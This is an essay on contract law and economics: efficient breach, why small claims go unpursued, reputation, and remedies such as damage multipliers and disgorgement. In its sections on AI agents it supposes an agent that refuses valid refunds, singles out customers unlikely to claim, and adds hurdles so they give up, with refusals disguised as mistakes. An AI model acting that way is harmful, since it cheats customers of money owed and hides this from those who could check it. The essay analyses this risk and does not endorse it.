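# AI agents, small breaches of contract, and damages that are never claimed

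## Contract damages, efficient breach and the small claim

According to the economic theory of efficient breach, breaking a contract can be better overall when the party who breaks it gains more than the other party loses and pays for that loss. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly with commercial deals in mind, where the injured party has a lawyer and enough at stake to use one. A customer with a $30 complaint usually has no lawyer and too little at stake to hire one, and so doesn't pursue it. Companies have begun to use AI agents, which are AI systems that act with little human supervision, to handle invoices, refund requests and cancellations. An agent can make the same small decision many thousands of times, so the unclaimed money can add up to a large sum.

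### Breach and its remedies

A breach is a failure, without a legal excuse, to do what a contract requires. For example, a seller may not deliver the goods, a builder may do bad work, or a customer may not pay the bill. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the victim generally does not have to prove that the other side was at fault. Courts normally award money, usually as expectation damages, which put the victim in the position they would have been in if the contract had been performed.

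Expectation damages are more generous than they may sound. Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, compares them with two other measures, following a 1936 article by Lon Fuller and William Perdue. Restitution gives back what the victim handed over. Reliance damages put the victim where they would have been had they never signed. Suppose a café pays a $50 deposit on a coffee machine and spends $80 on plumbing that is useless without it. With the machine, the café would have made $300 after all expenses. If the machine never comes and the café can find no other, restitution is $50, reliance damages are $130, and expectation damages are $430, which covers both the $130 spent and the $300 lost profit. Fuller and Perdue found expectation damages puzzling because they "compensate" the victim for a profit it never had. The theory of efficient breach began as an answer to that puzzle.

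A court can also order the party in breach to do what it promised. This remedy, called specific performance, is the exception in the common law. Posner (2009), in *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker*, says it is for cases where damages are unavailable and the victim would otherwise get nothing. The civil-law systems of continental Europe allow it more widely in principle, though Posner thinks the differences in outcome are small and shrinking. For an unpaid bill the difference hardly matters, since performance and damages both mean paying money.

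### An efficient breach in numbers

A seller agrees to sell a machine part for $100 to a buyer who values it at $120. Before delivery, a second buyer with a more urgent job offers $160. The seller has only one part, and the first buyer cannot get another elsewhere.

If the seller delivers as agreed, it receives $100 and the first buyer is $20 ahead. If the seller takes the better offer, the first buyer loses that $20 gain, which a court would award as damages. The seller collects $160, pays the first buyer $20 and keeps $140, which is $40 more than if it had delivered as agreed. The first buyer is still $20 ahead, and the second buyer has the part and presumably values it at $160 or more.

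Craswell, in *Instrumental Theories of Compensation* (2003), works through a similar case and stresses that the same damages also prevent inefficient breaches. Suppose the second buyer had offered only $110. After paying $20 in damages, the seller would be left with $90, less than the contract price, so it would deliver to the first buyer. That is the right result, because an offer of $110 is no evidence that the second buyer values the part at more than $120.

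All of this depends on the first buyer getting the $20. The table gives what the seller ends up with.

| Second buyer's offer | Seller delivers as promised | Seller breaches and pays damages | Seller breaches and pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | $100 | $140 | $160 |
| $110 | $100 | $90 | $110 |

In the top row the part still goes to the person who values it most, but the first buyer is now $20 worse off, so it is no longer true that nobody loses. The bottom row is a bigger problem for the theory, because without damages the seller also breaches for $110, gaining $10 while the first buyer loses $20. Any offer above $100 is now enough to make breach profitable. Damages therefore compensate the victim and also deter breaches that destroy value, while still allowing those that create it. If the first buyer had paid the $100 in advance, the claim would be for $120, and a seller who ignored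 it would keep both buyers' money.

Under specific performance, the part could still have gone to its better use, because a first buyer who could insist on delivery could also sell that right. Any release payment between $20 and $60 would leave both sides better off than delivery would, and a payment of $40 would split the gain evenly. Posner objects that each side would have nobody else to bargain with, so the haggling would be costly and might fail, and the gain from the better use would then be lost. Klass takes the possibility of such a deal more seriously and concludes that the simple theory shows only that expectation damages are one way to get efficient decisions. Under either remedy, the first buyer has to come forward and assert a right.

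### From Holmes to Posner

The usual starting point is Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts and later on the US Supreme Court. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes proposed looking at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about what the courts will do to him. To such a person, the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it. According to *Oliver Wendell Holmes’s Theory of Contract Law*, Holmes was already writing in 1872 that there is strictly speaking no duty to perform. Perillo (2000), in *Misreading Oliver Wendell Holmes on Efficient Breach and Tortious Interference*, disputes the attribution of the later theory of efficient breach to Holmes. According to Klass, economists turned Holmes's description of how the bad man sees a contract into a recommendation about how the law should treat one.

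Klass credits the economic version to a 1970 article by Robert Birmingham, and its spread to the first edition of Posner's textbook, *Economic Analysis of Law*, in 1972. In 1977 Goetz and Scott, in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle*, described a contractual obligation as a choice between performing and paying compensation. They called the rule efficient if compensation "adequately mirrors the value of performance". Posner's 2009 article is the most uncompromising statement. It
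 argues that a contract is an option to perform or pay, and that no blame attaches to a deliberate breach "as long as you pay the damages awarded by the court". That condition presupposes a lawsuit, because a court awards damages only if somebody has sued.

Klass reports that few economists would now defend the theory in this simple form. Some critics object that a seller who promises to deliver is obliged to deliver, even when breaching would be more efficient. Others doubt the theory's factual assumptions, such as that the seller knows what the part is worth to the buyer. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law from the early 1980s, tentatively endorsed the theory but said that it ignores the cost of resolving disputes, a defect that is "especially significant where the amount in controversy is small".

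### Three small breaches

Most small breaches look rather different from the sale of the machine part. Three kinds are typical.

A freelance designer delivers a logo and bills a company $250, and the company pays $200 or nothing. Posner describes a larger case of the same sort, in which a customer refuses to pay for a finished swimming pool because he knows the builder is desperate for cash and will settle for less. Courts will not hold the builder to the lower price, but the builder has to get to court first.

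A customer returns a $30 pair of headphones to a company within the period the terms of sale allow, and the company refuses a refund for a reason that is not in the terms.

A subscriber cancels in the way the contract provides, but the company ignores the cancellation and keeps charging $15 a month. The loss starts smaller than in the other two cases and grows until the subscriber notices.

None of these breaches moves anything to a better use. The designer's $50 is worth $50 to the company, so the gain equals the loss and there is no surplus from which to compensate anyone. Klass calls a breach opportunistic when one side tries to take the benefit of the bargain without bearing its agreed cost. His main example is a buyer who uses the goods and then refuses to pay for them, and another is an insurer that knowingly denies a valid claim. Such breaches are not even arguably efficient, and they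 do harm beyond the sum at stake because sellers become less willing to give credit and spend more on securing payment. Posner agrees about breaches that merely exploit the other party's vulnerability. In a later edition of his textbook, quoted by Klass, he suggests that we might as well "throw the book at" the promisor in such cases.

Efficient breach therefore does not justify these practices, and its leading advocate does not claim that it does. There may be borderline cases. A company that would have to spend $12 checking whether a $5 refund is due could argue that refusing saves more than it costs, though paying without checking would also save the $12. The theory does explain why a purely self-interested company would refrain. If it keeps $30 that belongs to a customer and must later pay $30 in damages, it gains nothing and has the trouble of a dispute. One common objection to the theory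 does not apply here, since both sides know the loss to the cent. But the company has this reason to refrain only if it expects to pay the damages, and ordinary contract law adds little to them. Courts do not generally award punitive damages for breach of contract, opportunistic or otherwise, and the main exception that judges have made concerns insurance companies that fail to defend their policyholders against lawsuits.

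### Why few people sue over $30

Even if the customer with the headphones is certain to win, she has to find the receipt, write to the company, wait, write again, fill in a court form and perhaps take a morning off work. If her time is worth $20 an hour, two hours of this are worth more than the refund. A lawyer would cost many times as much, and Goetz and Scott point out that American contract law does not let the victim recover attorneys' fees from the party in breach. They think the damages rules as a whole tend to undercompensate victims. Any doubt about the outcome makes the claim even less worthwhile. This is a small-value breach, meaning that the loss is worth less than the money and effort needed to pursue it alone, and the sensible response is usually to drop it.

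Posner made the same point as a judge in *Carnegie v. Household International*, a federal appeal decided in 2004, where he wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". The case concerned loans that a bank had made against customers' expected tax refunds. Feldman's summary of the case, *Carnegie v. Household International, Inc*, reports that there were 17 million borrowers, each seeking between $15 and $30, or between $255 million and $510 million in total. Hardly one of these claims was worth bringing by itself, so the borrowers used a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims. Klerman explains in *Posner and Class Actions* that Posner valued class actions because without them nobody brings the small cases, and nothing deters wrongs that may be large in total.

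The enforcement gap is the difference between the damages a company legally owes and the damages it pays. This gap weakens the company's incentive to perform. In one of Craswell's examples, a $200 award that only half of wrongdoers pay deters about as well as a $100 award that all of them pay.

When the ordinary rule on damages doesn't work for businesses, they usually agree on a sum in advance. Goetz and Scott expect parties to do this whenever negotiating costs less than relying on the ordinary rule, but nobody negotiates the terms of a $15 subscription. Even if a customer did get a promise of $300 for every refund wrongly refused, a court might well refuse to enforce it, because the common law does not enforce a clause that fixes a sum to scare the other side into performing. Posner normally infers that a rule is good when parties leave it in place, but he makes an exception for consumers'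 contracts for inexpensive items.

### Where AI agents come in

An AI agent that handles a company's bills reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery record, and pays it, queries it or delays payment. An agent that handles refunds reads the customer's message, looks up the purchase, applies the company's terms, and either sends the money or writes a refusal. An agent that handles cancellations may confirm the request and stop the charges, offer a discount first, or ask for another step. In each case the agent acts for the company, its principal, and the company still owes the debt.

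The agent's policy, the rule it applies to every case of a kind, matters most. A clerk who wrongly refuses one refund keeps $30 for the company, but an agent that refuses the first request in 10,000 valid cases holds back $300,000, at almost no cost per refusal. The company keeps whatever part of that customers don't ask for again. No one has to tell the agent to refuse valid refunds. An instruction to keep refund costs down might be enough, if the agent finds that refusing works. The problem is not new, since companies could already do much of this with form letters and badly staffed telephone lines, but staff cost money and some of them object. An agent could also learn which customers tend to give up, though it could just as easily pay every valid claim within a minute.

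The question is whether AI agents that can easily refuse or ignore thousands of small obligations will exploit the weak enforcement of small claims, and whether rules written for single disputes will miss it when they do. Some hold that ordinary damages, together with reputation and the wish for repeat business, already keep small breaches within tolerable limits. Others want the law to account for damages that nobody claims, for example by making companies that do face a claim pay more than the loss. Still others hold that an agent should keep its principal's small obligations whether or not anyone will sue. Much of the disagreement is about facts, including how many victims get their money back and how automated systems have handled small debts so far. People also disagree about how AI agents behave in tests where breach goes unpunished, how far class actions and regulators can reach a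 pattern of small wrongs, and whether AI tools will help claimants bring the claims that people now abandon.

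## The case that damages and markets discipline small breaches well enough

People who see no special problem in small breaches accept that victims hardly ever sue over them. They argue that companies mostly pay their small debts for other reasons, and that a legal system that pursued every unpaid $30 would cost more than it recovered.

### Reputation

David Friedman, in the book chapter *The Economics of Contract*, describes a man who buys a sports jacket from a store that promises his money back if he is unhappy with it. He returns it after his wife tells him it is the wrong size. The store knows he would never sue, but it refunds him because it wants to keep him as a customer and avoid a reputation for cheating people. Friedman thinks reputation may do more than anything else to enforce agreements.

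Friedman considers store refunds an easy case for reputation because the sums are small, the facts are simple and the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Building a house is a harder case because a customer who wants to pay less than the agreed price can invent faults in the work, and outsiders won't know whom to believe. If Friedman is right, reputation works best for roughly the claims that are too small for the courts.

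Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the wish for repeat business is enough by itself to make a firm keep its promises. They assume that no court enforces anything, that managers place no value on honesty, and that if a firm cheats one customer, every other customer soon knows and stops buying. The firm then keeps its promise if the present value of the profit it would lose on future sales is larger than the one-time gain from cheating.

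Even if every customer hears about a firm's cheating, the threat of losing their business can fail to deter it. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the firm has no future profit to lose, so it cheats. Klein and Leffler conclude that, to deter cheating, customers must pay more than the firm could save by closing down and reselling its assets. That margin can come from a price above the competitive level, or from money the firm has spent on things it cannot resell, such as brand advertising.

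Suppose a company makes $5 a year from a typical customer and the interest rate is 5 percent, so that the customer's future business is worth $100. Cheating each customer out of $30 would lose the company money if they all left. But if only some of them notice and leave, and they tell nobody, cheating is profitable as long as fewer than 30 percent leave. Klein and Leffler acknowledge in a footnote that imperfect communication, forgetful customers and a steady supply of new ones all make cheating more profitable.

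Customers can communicate better than they could in 1981. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) cite a finding that an extra half star on Yelp, a review website, makes restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often. Johnston (2006), in *The Return of Bargain*, cites a poll in which 91 percent of customers considered return policies very important in deciding where to buy. But only about a quarter of customers ever return anything, whereas everyone who eats at a restaurant can judge the meal. When a company refuses a refund, the customer sees only that refusal and can't tell whether it was a mistake or a policy.

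Reputation also protects some victims of small breaches much better than others. The customer with the headphones is in much the same position as Friedman's man with the jacket. The subscriber who cancels is already leaving, so the company can't lose much of her business by ignoring her and has to worry mainly about what she tells other people. The freelance designer's complaint would have to reach other designers, since the company's customers probably don't care whether it pays for its logos. MacLeod, in a survey of research on contract enforcement, finds that how well repeat purchase works depends heavily on the good or service, and that better law can often help.

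### Strict terms, applied leniently

A company may also have good reasons not to promise much. Bebchuk and Posner (2006), in *One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets*, observe that a large seller has a reputation to lose and an individual customer usually has none. If a store promised a refund to any dissatisfied customer, it would have to pay customers who had worn a coat all winter, because a court cannot easily tell them from the honest ones. The store can avoid this by promising less and giving refunds as a matter of policy. Similarly, a hotel with a fixed check-out time usually lets a guest leave a little late without charge, but keeps the right to charge one who stays until the evening.

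The model compares a legal right to a refund with leaving refunds to the store's discretion. Suppose a return costs the store $10. It is worth $20 to an honest customer and $4 to an opportunistic one, who has already had all the use he wanted from the product. Four in five returns are honest. If customers have a legal right to a refund, the average net gain per return is 0.8 × $10 minus 0.2 × $6, or $6.80. If the store has discretion and refuses only the opportunists, the average across all attempted returns is $8. If it refuses everybody, the gain is zero. The advantage of discretion therefore depends on the store wanting a reputation for fair dealing.

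Bebchuk's book contract let the publisher print without his corrections if he returned the proofs late, and the publisher would not change the clause. When he and his co-author returned the proofs a little late, the publisher waited for their corrections.

Johnston collected evidence that companies often treat customers better than their contracts require. In the American rent-to-own trade, where customers rent furniture and appliances that they can eventually own, about half of customers had been late with a payment, and the vast majority of those rated their treatment as good or very good. Large retailers accepted returns so freely that some customers bought things, used them and took them back for a refund. In consumer electronics, more than 70 percent of returned products had no significant defect. Some stores responded with software that checked a customer's identification against a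 record of past returns and showed the clerk whether to refuse. The company behind one such system said it rejected one return in a thousand. These figures are from the early 2000s, so they don't show how common abuse is today, but any rule that made every refund automatic would have to deal with it.

The obvious worry is that companies are lenient to whoever complains loudest. Johnston agrees that they often are, and thinks they benefit from this, because the customers who complain tend to be the ones whose business and opinions are worth most. Suppose a service costs $50 to provide, and the company spends another $10 on satisfying each customer who complains. If one customer in five complains, a price that just covers costs is $52. The four who don't complain each pay $2 towards benefits they never receive. In a 2002 survey that Johnston reports, 10 percent of American adults had asked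 a hospital to lower a bill in the past year, and 45 percent of those who asked got a reduction. Many of the other 90 percent will have had no bill to dispute, but presumably some would have paid less if they had asked.

Johnston expects competition to limit this subsidy, since a rival could offer the plain service for $50 and take the quiet customers. His example is low-cost airlines, which drew passengers away from older carriers that rewarded their best customers with upgrades. So the practice should last only where competition is fairly weak. This is in some tension with Bebchuk and Posner's account, since they assume a competitive market throughout.

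Both papers are mainly about favours beyond what the contract requires, while the customer with the headphones only wants what the contract already gives her. A company that pays refunds it doesn't owe will often pay those it does. But Johnston also describes a truly opportunistic firm, which looks forgiving and then refuses on technical grounds that customers cannot assess. He thinks this would be profitable only where people buy rarely and in small amounts, and don't hear about each other's experiences. Bebchuk and Posner likewise confine their argument to repeat sellers with well-informed customers. They also make a testable prediction that a seller whose strict terms are harmless will rarely insist on them, while one who is exploiting customers' ignorance nearly always will.

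The Cato Institute's *Consumer Protection without Law* takes this argument further and proposes that customers have no enforceable rights under the contract at all. A company could still collect only the posted price, and customers could recover anything more it took by fraud. A subscriber whom a company knowingly kept charging would presumably still have a claim, but she would have no more reason than before to spend a morning pursuing $15.

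### The cost of enforcing small claims

Even if reputation fails and a company keeps some money it owes, it may still be better if nobody sues. Shavell (1982), in *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, points out that a victim weighs her own gains from a lawsuit but ignores the costs it imposes on everyone else and its effect on how other potential defendants behave. Shavell (1999), in *The Level of Litigation*, gives an example in which an injurer causes a $500 loss that nothing could have prevented, and a lawsuit costs each side $125. The victim sues because she spends $125 to recover $500, but the lawsuit uses up $250 and prevents no harm.

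The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. In another of Shavell's examples, a lawsuit still costs each side $125, but the loss is $100 and the injurer could prevent it by spending $1. Nobody will spend $125 to recover $100, so the injurer doesn't spend the $1 and the loss happens. If victims were willing to sue, the injurer would spend the $1, preventing both the loss and the lawsuit.

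Shavell's general condition covers both cases. Let *h* be the loss and *c* the total cost of a lawsuit to both sides and the courts. Let *x* be what the injurer spends on avoiding the loss when victims sue, and *p(x)* the chance that it happens anyway. Without lawsuits the injurer spends nothing, so lawsuits are worth having only if

*p(0)h* ≥ *x* + *p(x)(h + c)*.

With the other figures fixed, this holds only when the loss is above some threshold. That threshold may not match the loss at which victims find it worthwhile to sue.

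Suppose a small-claims case over a $30 refund costs everyone together $400. By spending $1 per claim on checking, the company could reduce wrongful refusals to 1 percent of valid claims. If every customer it still wrongly refused went to court, the cost per claim would be $1 plus 1 percent of $430, or $5.30. If the company would otherwise refuse half of all valid claims, the cost without lawsuits is $15 per claim, and enforcement is worth paying for. If it would refuse only a tenth, the cost is $3, and enforcement costs more than it saves. So the argument that leaving small claims unenforced saves money holds only if reputation, or something like it, keeps wrongful refusals low.

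Shavell's model concerns accidents, which destroy things, whereas a withheld refund moves $30 from a customer to a company. This difference helps the case against enforcement. An economist who cares only about total wealth would ignore the $30 and count the side effects, such as customers becoming reluctant to buy from sellers they don't know, and these might be small. But someone who argues this way has given up the claim that the victim ends up no worse off, which was a large part of efficient breach's appeal.

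### What the customer paid for

Markovits and Schwartz (2011), in *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, defend ordinary damages as part of what the parties agreed to. Like Posner, they read a contract as a choice between performing and paying damages, so a seller who pays has kept the contract and breaches it only by doing neither. They call efficient breach a myth because no breach in this sense is efficient.

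Markovits and Schwartz argue that a buyer limited to ordinary damages already shares in the seller's gain from a better offer, because he pays a lower price. They are answering critics who complain that the seller keeps the whole gain. In their example, a product costs 6 to make and the buyer values it at 10. If he can insist on delivery, the price is 8. When somebody else offers 12, the seller has to pay him 3 for permission to sell elsewhere. That covers the 2 he would have gained from delivery and half of the remaining 2 that the seller gains by switching buyers. The seller is left with 12 − 6 − 3 = 3. If the buyer can only claim damages, competition between sellers brings the price down to 7. His damages are 10 − 7 = 3, and the seller again keeps 3. The buyer does equally well under either rule, and Markovits and Schwartz prefer damages, which avoid the cost of haggling.

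This argument answers the critics well, but it doesn't easily apply to a $30 refund. Markovits and Schwartz limit themselves to commercial deals between parties who know what their contracts do, and they assume that courts can find out what performance was worth. Their buyer gets the lower price because sellers compete for someone who understands what each remedy is worth to him. People buying headphones can't compare how often each seller breaks its return policy, even if they can perhaps compare the policies themselves.

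More importantly, a company that keeps the customer's $30 has neither performed nor paid. This is a true breach by their definition, and they say in a footnote that they have no moral objection to penalties above ordinary damages for it. Their defense of sellers who pay therefore doesn't extend to a seller who counts on the customer giving up.

One could still defend the argument from price by saying that competition might return the withheld money to customers. If every seller wrongly withheld a $30 refund from one customer in twenty, the price of the headphones might fall by $1.50. Customers as a group would then lose nothing, but one in twenty would be $28.50 worse off without having agreed to the gamble. This defence also conflicts with the argument from reputation. Klein and Leffler found that a firm keeps its promises because it expects future profit, and the lower price would take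 away part of that profit.

### Which premises an AI agent could alter

Much of this still holds when a company uses an AI agent. Klein and Leffler's argument does not depend on honest staff, so replacing a conscientious clerk with an agent does not weaken it. A company with a valuable brand still has the same reason to pay its refunds, and in some tests a model has paid refunds and still won. Using an agent also does not change what the company owes, or the distinction Markovits and Schwartz draw between a seller who pays damages and one who does not.

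An agent might undermine the assumption that a company cannot cheat one customer without losing the others. With access to purchase histories, it could refuse refunds to the customers least likely to come back or complain. In the earlier example, a customer's future business was worth $100. If another customer's is worth only $10, refusing her $30 refund is profitable even if she is certain to leave, as long as nobody else hears of it. Companies were sorting customers well before modern AI. Johnston describes airline staff whose screens showed each passenger's fare and frequent-flyer status, and who followed fixed rules about who got an upgrade. He notes that with better data, companies relied less on complaints to identify the customers they wanted to keep.

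An agent could use the same data to find honest customers who don't complain and pay them without being asked, which would remove much of the unfairness in rewarding those who complain most. If the company judged the agent only on refund costs, the agent would probably refuse to pay them instead, and outsiders might find the refusals hard to spot, since each would look like an ordinary mistake.

AI agents probably weaken the argument from cost. Shavell shows that the more effective care is, the smaller the loss at which lawsuits become worthwhile. In two of his examples, which differ only in how much protection a dollar of care buys, the threshold falls from $22,888 to $1,151 when care becomes 250 times as productive. Both figures are only illustrative and far above $30. But an agent can check an order and a return date for a few cents, which makes wrongful refusals much cheaper to avoid,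 so a credible threat of enforcement would prevent more of them for the same money.

An agent's conversations also leave a written record. Johnston wants courts to enforce promises that employees make beyond the standard terms, but only on very strong evidence, because some customers would invent such promises. A saved chat in which the agent agrees to a refund would often prove the promise, for those customers who go to court. But customers could also use AI tools to produce many plausible false claims, which would give honest companies a better reason than they had in 2006 to keep some discretion over refunds.

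## The case that unclaimed damages must be priced in

Some lawyers and economists accept that a contract leaves a company free to perform or pay damages, and object only that the damages are too low. Damages are supposed to make a company bear the loss it causes when it breaks a promise. If most victims never claim, the company bears a small fraction of that loss, and it will break promises it would have kept if everyone had claimed. They usually propose making the company pay more to the few who do claim, so that on average it pays as much as its customers lose.

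This departs from the theory of efficient breach less than it may seem to. Craswell explains that economists don't value compensation for its own sake. They look for the sum that leads people to behave best, and in the early models, where every victim collects, that sum happened to equal the victim's loss. Parisi, Porat and Bix (2024), in *Opportunistic Breach of Contract*, report that even Shavell, who has defended efficient breach against its moral critics, thinks breach can be immoral when the damages are less than the loss.

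### When refusing a refund pays

Suppose a company is deciding whether to refuse refunds that it owes. Let *g* be its gain from each refusal, *c* the cost of carrying the refusal out, and *q* the claim rate, which is the share of victims who pursue a breach far enough to get compensation. Let *D* be the damages and *k* the company's own cost of dealing with a claim. The company gains *g* and spends *c* every time it refuses, and in a fraction *q* of cases it also pays *D* + *k*. On average, refusing is profitable when

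*g* > *c* + *q*(*D* + *k*).

If every customer claimed, *q* would be 1. With damages equal to the customer's loss, the company would then refuse only if its gain exceeded that loss plus its own costs, so any such breach would be efficient. At lower claim rates the right-hand side shrinks, and the company can also profit from breaches that destroy value.

In an invented example, a company owes 100,000 refunds of $30 each. Only 4 percent of the customers it refuses will claim, and each claim costs it $20 to handle on top of the $30. A refusal costs the company 20 cents with an AI agent but $32 with staff, who have to read the request, find a reason, write back and answer the follow-up calls.

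| | Staff | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refund kept | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Cost of refusing | $32.00 | $0.20 |
| Average cost of claims (4% of $50) | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Result per refusal | −$4.00 | +$27.80 |
| Result for 100,000 refusals | −$400,000 | +$2,780,000 |

When staff handle refunds, the company pays them because refusing is too much work. The threat of damages adds only $2 to the cost of each refusal. When the agent handles refunds, that $2 is almost the only thing discouraging the company from refusing them.

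The $32 figure matters a good deal because refusing is profitable whenever it costs less than $28. A company that could turn customers away with a $5 form letter would have gained $23 a case before it had an agent, so the agent adds less than $5 a case. The example therefore applies better to obligations that companies used to handle case by case than to those they had already automated.

Someone who trusts reputation to keep companies honest would add to the right-hand side the cost of the future business a company loses by refusing a refund. But a company that pays refunds for that reason is keeping its promises because of the market, and hardly because of damages.

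### What an agent changes

The most obvious change is that *c* falls. An agent can write a polite, specific refusal in seconds and answer the customer's objections for about the same price.

An agent can also pick out people who are unlikely to claim. Suppose that 80,000 of the 100,000 customers each have an 85 percent chance of claiming, and the other 20,000 each have only a 10 percent chance. Refusing everybody would lose the company $520,000, but refusing only the second group would gain it $496,000. Refusing refunds can therefore be profitable even when most customers would claim, provided the company can tell which ones are unlikely to. A clerk could make a fair guess from a customer's past orders and complaints, but the time spent studying one file might cost more than a $30 refund.

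Finally, the agent can learn who gives up, because it sees whether each customer comes back after a refusal. It might find that customers who paid by gift card seldom return, or that many people drop the matter when it asks for one more document. If the extra request cuts the claim rate from 4 to 2 percent, the company gains another dollar per case, or $100,000 in total.

This last change complicates proposals to set damages by the claim rate. Most simple versions treat *q* as a fact about customers, like how busy they are, but a company that can experiment on its customers partly chooses its own claim rate.

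### An unpaid debt creates no surplus

Advocates of efficient breach want the law to leave room for breaches that create value. None of these refusals does, so they give those advocates no reason to resist higher damages. In the example, the company owes $3 million and pays $120,000 to the 4,000 customers who claim, so its customers lose $2.88 million. The company gains $2.78 million, because it spends $100,000 on sending refusals and handling claims. The customers who claim also spend their own time and money. Since the company gains less than its customers lose, it could not compensate them in full and still be better off.

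The same is true of any refusal to pay a fixed sum, because the debtor gains exactly what the creditor loses, apart from handling costs. A company short of cash might need the money more urgently this month than the customer does, but it could ask her to wait and offer her interest.

Dodge (1999), in *The Case for Punitive Damages in Contracts*, calls a wilful breach opportunistic if it creates no new wealth. His examples include stonewalling and refusing in bad faith to pay a debt. He thinks punitive damages should be routine for these breaches, because deterring them doesn't prevent any new wealth from being created.

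Dodge would allow punitive damages for efficient breaches too. He argues that this would not force anyone to perform wastefully, because a seller with a better offer could pay the buyer for a release, and negotiating one usually costs less than having a court work out the buyer's loss. Posner would disagree because he expects such bargaining to be expensive. This dispute hardly matters for refunds, since neither of them defends keeping money that is plainly due.

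Higher damages can still do harm in other ways, by punishing honest mistakes, raising prices and encouraging lawsuits that cost more than they are worth.

### Multiplying the award

The best-known remedy is a damages multiplier, which raises the award above the loss to make up for victims who never claim. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In the simplest case, the right award is the loss divided by the claim rate. Craswell traces the idea to the English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in about 1800.

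With a claim rate of 4 percent, the multiplier is 25 and the award for a $30 refund is $750. The company in the example would stop gaining from refusals at a slightly lower award, $725, because it also bears the cost of refusing and of handling claims. Each refusal would then cost it 20 cents plus 4 percent of $745 (the award plus $20 for handling the claim), or $30. At $750, it loses a dollar on every refusal, so a company that cares only about money will pay all 100,000 refunds.

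If the company refuses anyway, it pays $750 to each of 4,000 people, or $3 million. That is the full amount it owed, but the other 96,000 customers still get nothing. The multiplier protects them only by deterring the company from refusing, so it doesn't help them if the company miscalculates or expects to be bankrupt by the time the claims arrive.

Multipliers also work badly when every company gets the same one. Suppose an honest company owes the same 100,000 refunds, pays 99,000 promptly and refuses 1,000 by mistake. Because it makes claiming easy, half of those 1,000 customers claim. A multiplier of 25 brings their awards to $375,000, although the company withheld only $30,000. The right multiplier for this company is 2. Craswell points out that the correct multiplier depends on each wrongdoer's own chance of escaping liability, so the results can look odd. Someone who behaves outrageously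 may be almost certain to be sued and so deserve a small multiplier, while someone whose conduct was barely unlawful may deserve a large one.

A court could instead use the same multiplier for everybody. Craswell reports that the most efficient uniform multiplier is generally lower than the average chance of escape would suggest, and can be below one. That multiplier depends on how quickly the chance of liability rises as conduct gets worse, which is harder to measure than the chance itself. A larger award also brings in more claimants, so the claim rate the court used to set the multiplier soon goes out of date.

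The company could avoid the multiplied award by paying $30 to anyone who complains twice. If it did this for nearly all of the 4,000 customers who persist, and only ten went to court, each of those ten awards would have to be about $278,000 to remove the profit from the other refusals. No court is likely to award that for a pair of headphones. A multiplier therefore has to apply early, for example to any refund the company pays only after wrongly refusing it once.

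### What higher damages do to customers

Customers buy from the company they sue, so they may end up paying for the damages themselves, unlike neighbours who sue a polluter but don't buy its products. Craswell (1996), in *Damage Multipliers in Market Relationships*, works out how this affects the best multiplier. A company that expects to pay more in damages raises its prices, so each customer pays a little more for a small chance of a large award. Customers who don't mind risk lose nothing by this, but those who dislike risk are worse off, because they in effect have to pay for a gamble they don't want.

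Craswell finds that the overall effect could raise or lower the best multiplier, but his simulations suggest cutting it by 4 to 40 percent. If that range held for the refund example, the award would fall from $750 to between $720 and $450. Refusing refunds would then be profitable again, though by only 20 cents a case at $720, compared with $11 at $450. The larger cut is doubtful here, because a company that pays its refunds has no multiplied damages to pass on, and few customers are badly troubled by a remote chance of winning a few hundred dollars.

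Craswell discusses an exception of this kind in *Promises and prices*. If the higher damages apply only to breaches that some sellers can avoid at no cost, those sellers have no reason to charge more. Refusing a refund that is clearly due looks like such a breach. Craswell doubts that the exception often holds, because a seller can't be sure what a court will later call wilful. A cautious company might double-check every refusal or pay doubtful claims, and both cost money. An AI agent would make the checking cheap, but it could do little about false claims that look genuine.

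Prices might also rise for a better reason. If sellers had been using withheld refunds to keep prices down, an effective multiplier would stop this, and prices would rise by roughly the amount withheld. Customers would pay a higher stated price and get their refunds. Craswell thinks buyers might well choose such a bargain, and notes that where enforcement is imperfect they may be willing to pay somewhat more to cover extra penalties.

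If the multiplier fails to deter breaches, customers who never claim do worst, because they pay the higher price and get neither the refund nor the $750. Craswell describes a similar problem with ordinary damages. Everyone pays the same price for a toaster, but when a faulty one causes a fire, people with expensive homes collect more. With small refunds, people who have the time and confidence to complain would collect at the expense of those who don't.

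The law could avoid some of this by making the company pay more than the customer receives. The company would pay $750, the customer would get her $30 and perhaps something for her trouble, and the rest would go to the state, much like a public fine. This removes the chance of a windfall and much of the temptation to invent claims. Craswell points out that the state would then have to police private settlements. If the customer can expect $50 from a judgment that would cost the company $750, both are better off settling privately for $200.

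### Taking the profit instead

A court could also ignore the claim rate and order disgorgement, which takes away the company's profit from the breach regardless of what the victim lost. American courts have traditionally refused this remedy in contract cases, but section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, an unofficial summary of American law published in 2011, supports it for some breaches. Parisi and colleagues quote the section in full. It lets the victim claim the profit instead of damages if the breach was deliberate and profitable and ordinary damages would not adequately protect her. Damages are usually inadequate if they would not buy her a full equivalent of the promised performance.

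The seller of the machine part made $60 more by selling to the second buyer than it would have by delivering to the first. The first buyer lost $20 and could not get another part. Under section 39 he could presumably claim the $60, and a seller who expected this would have no reason to breach without asking him first.

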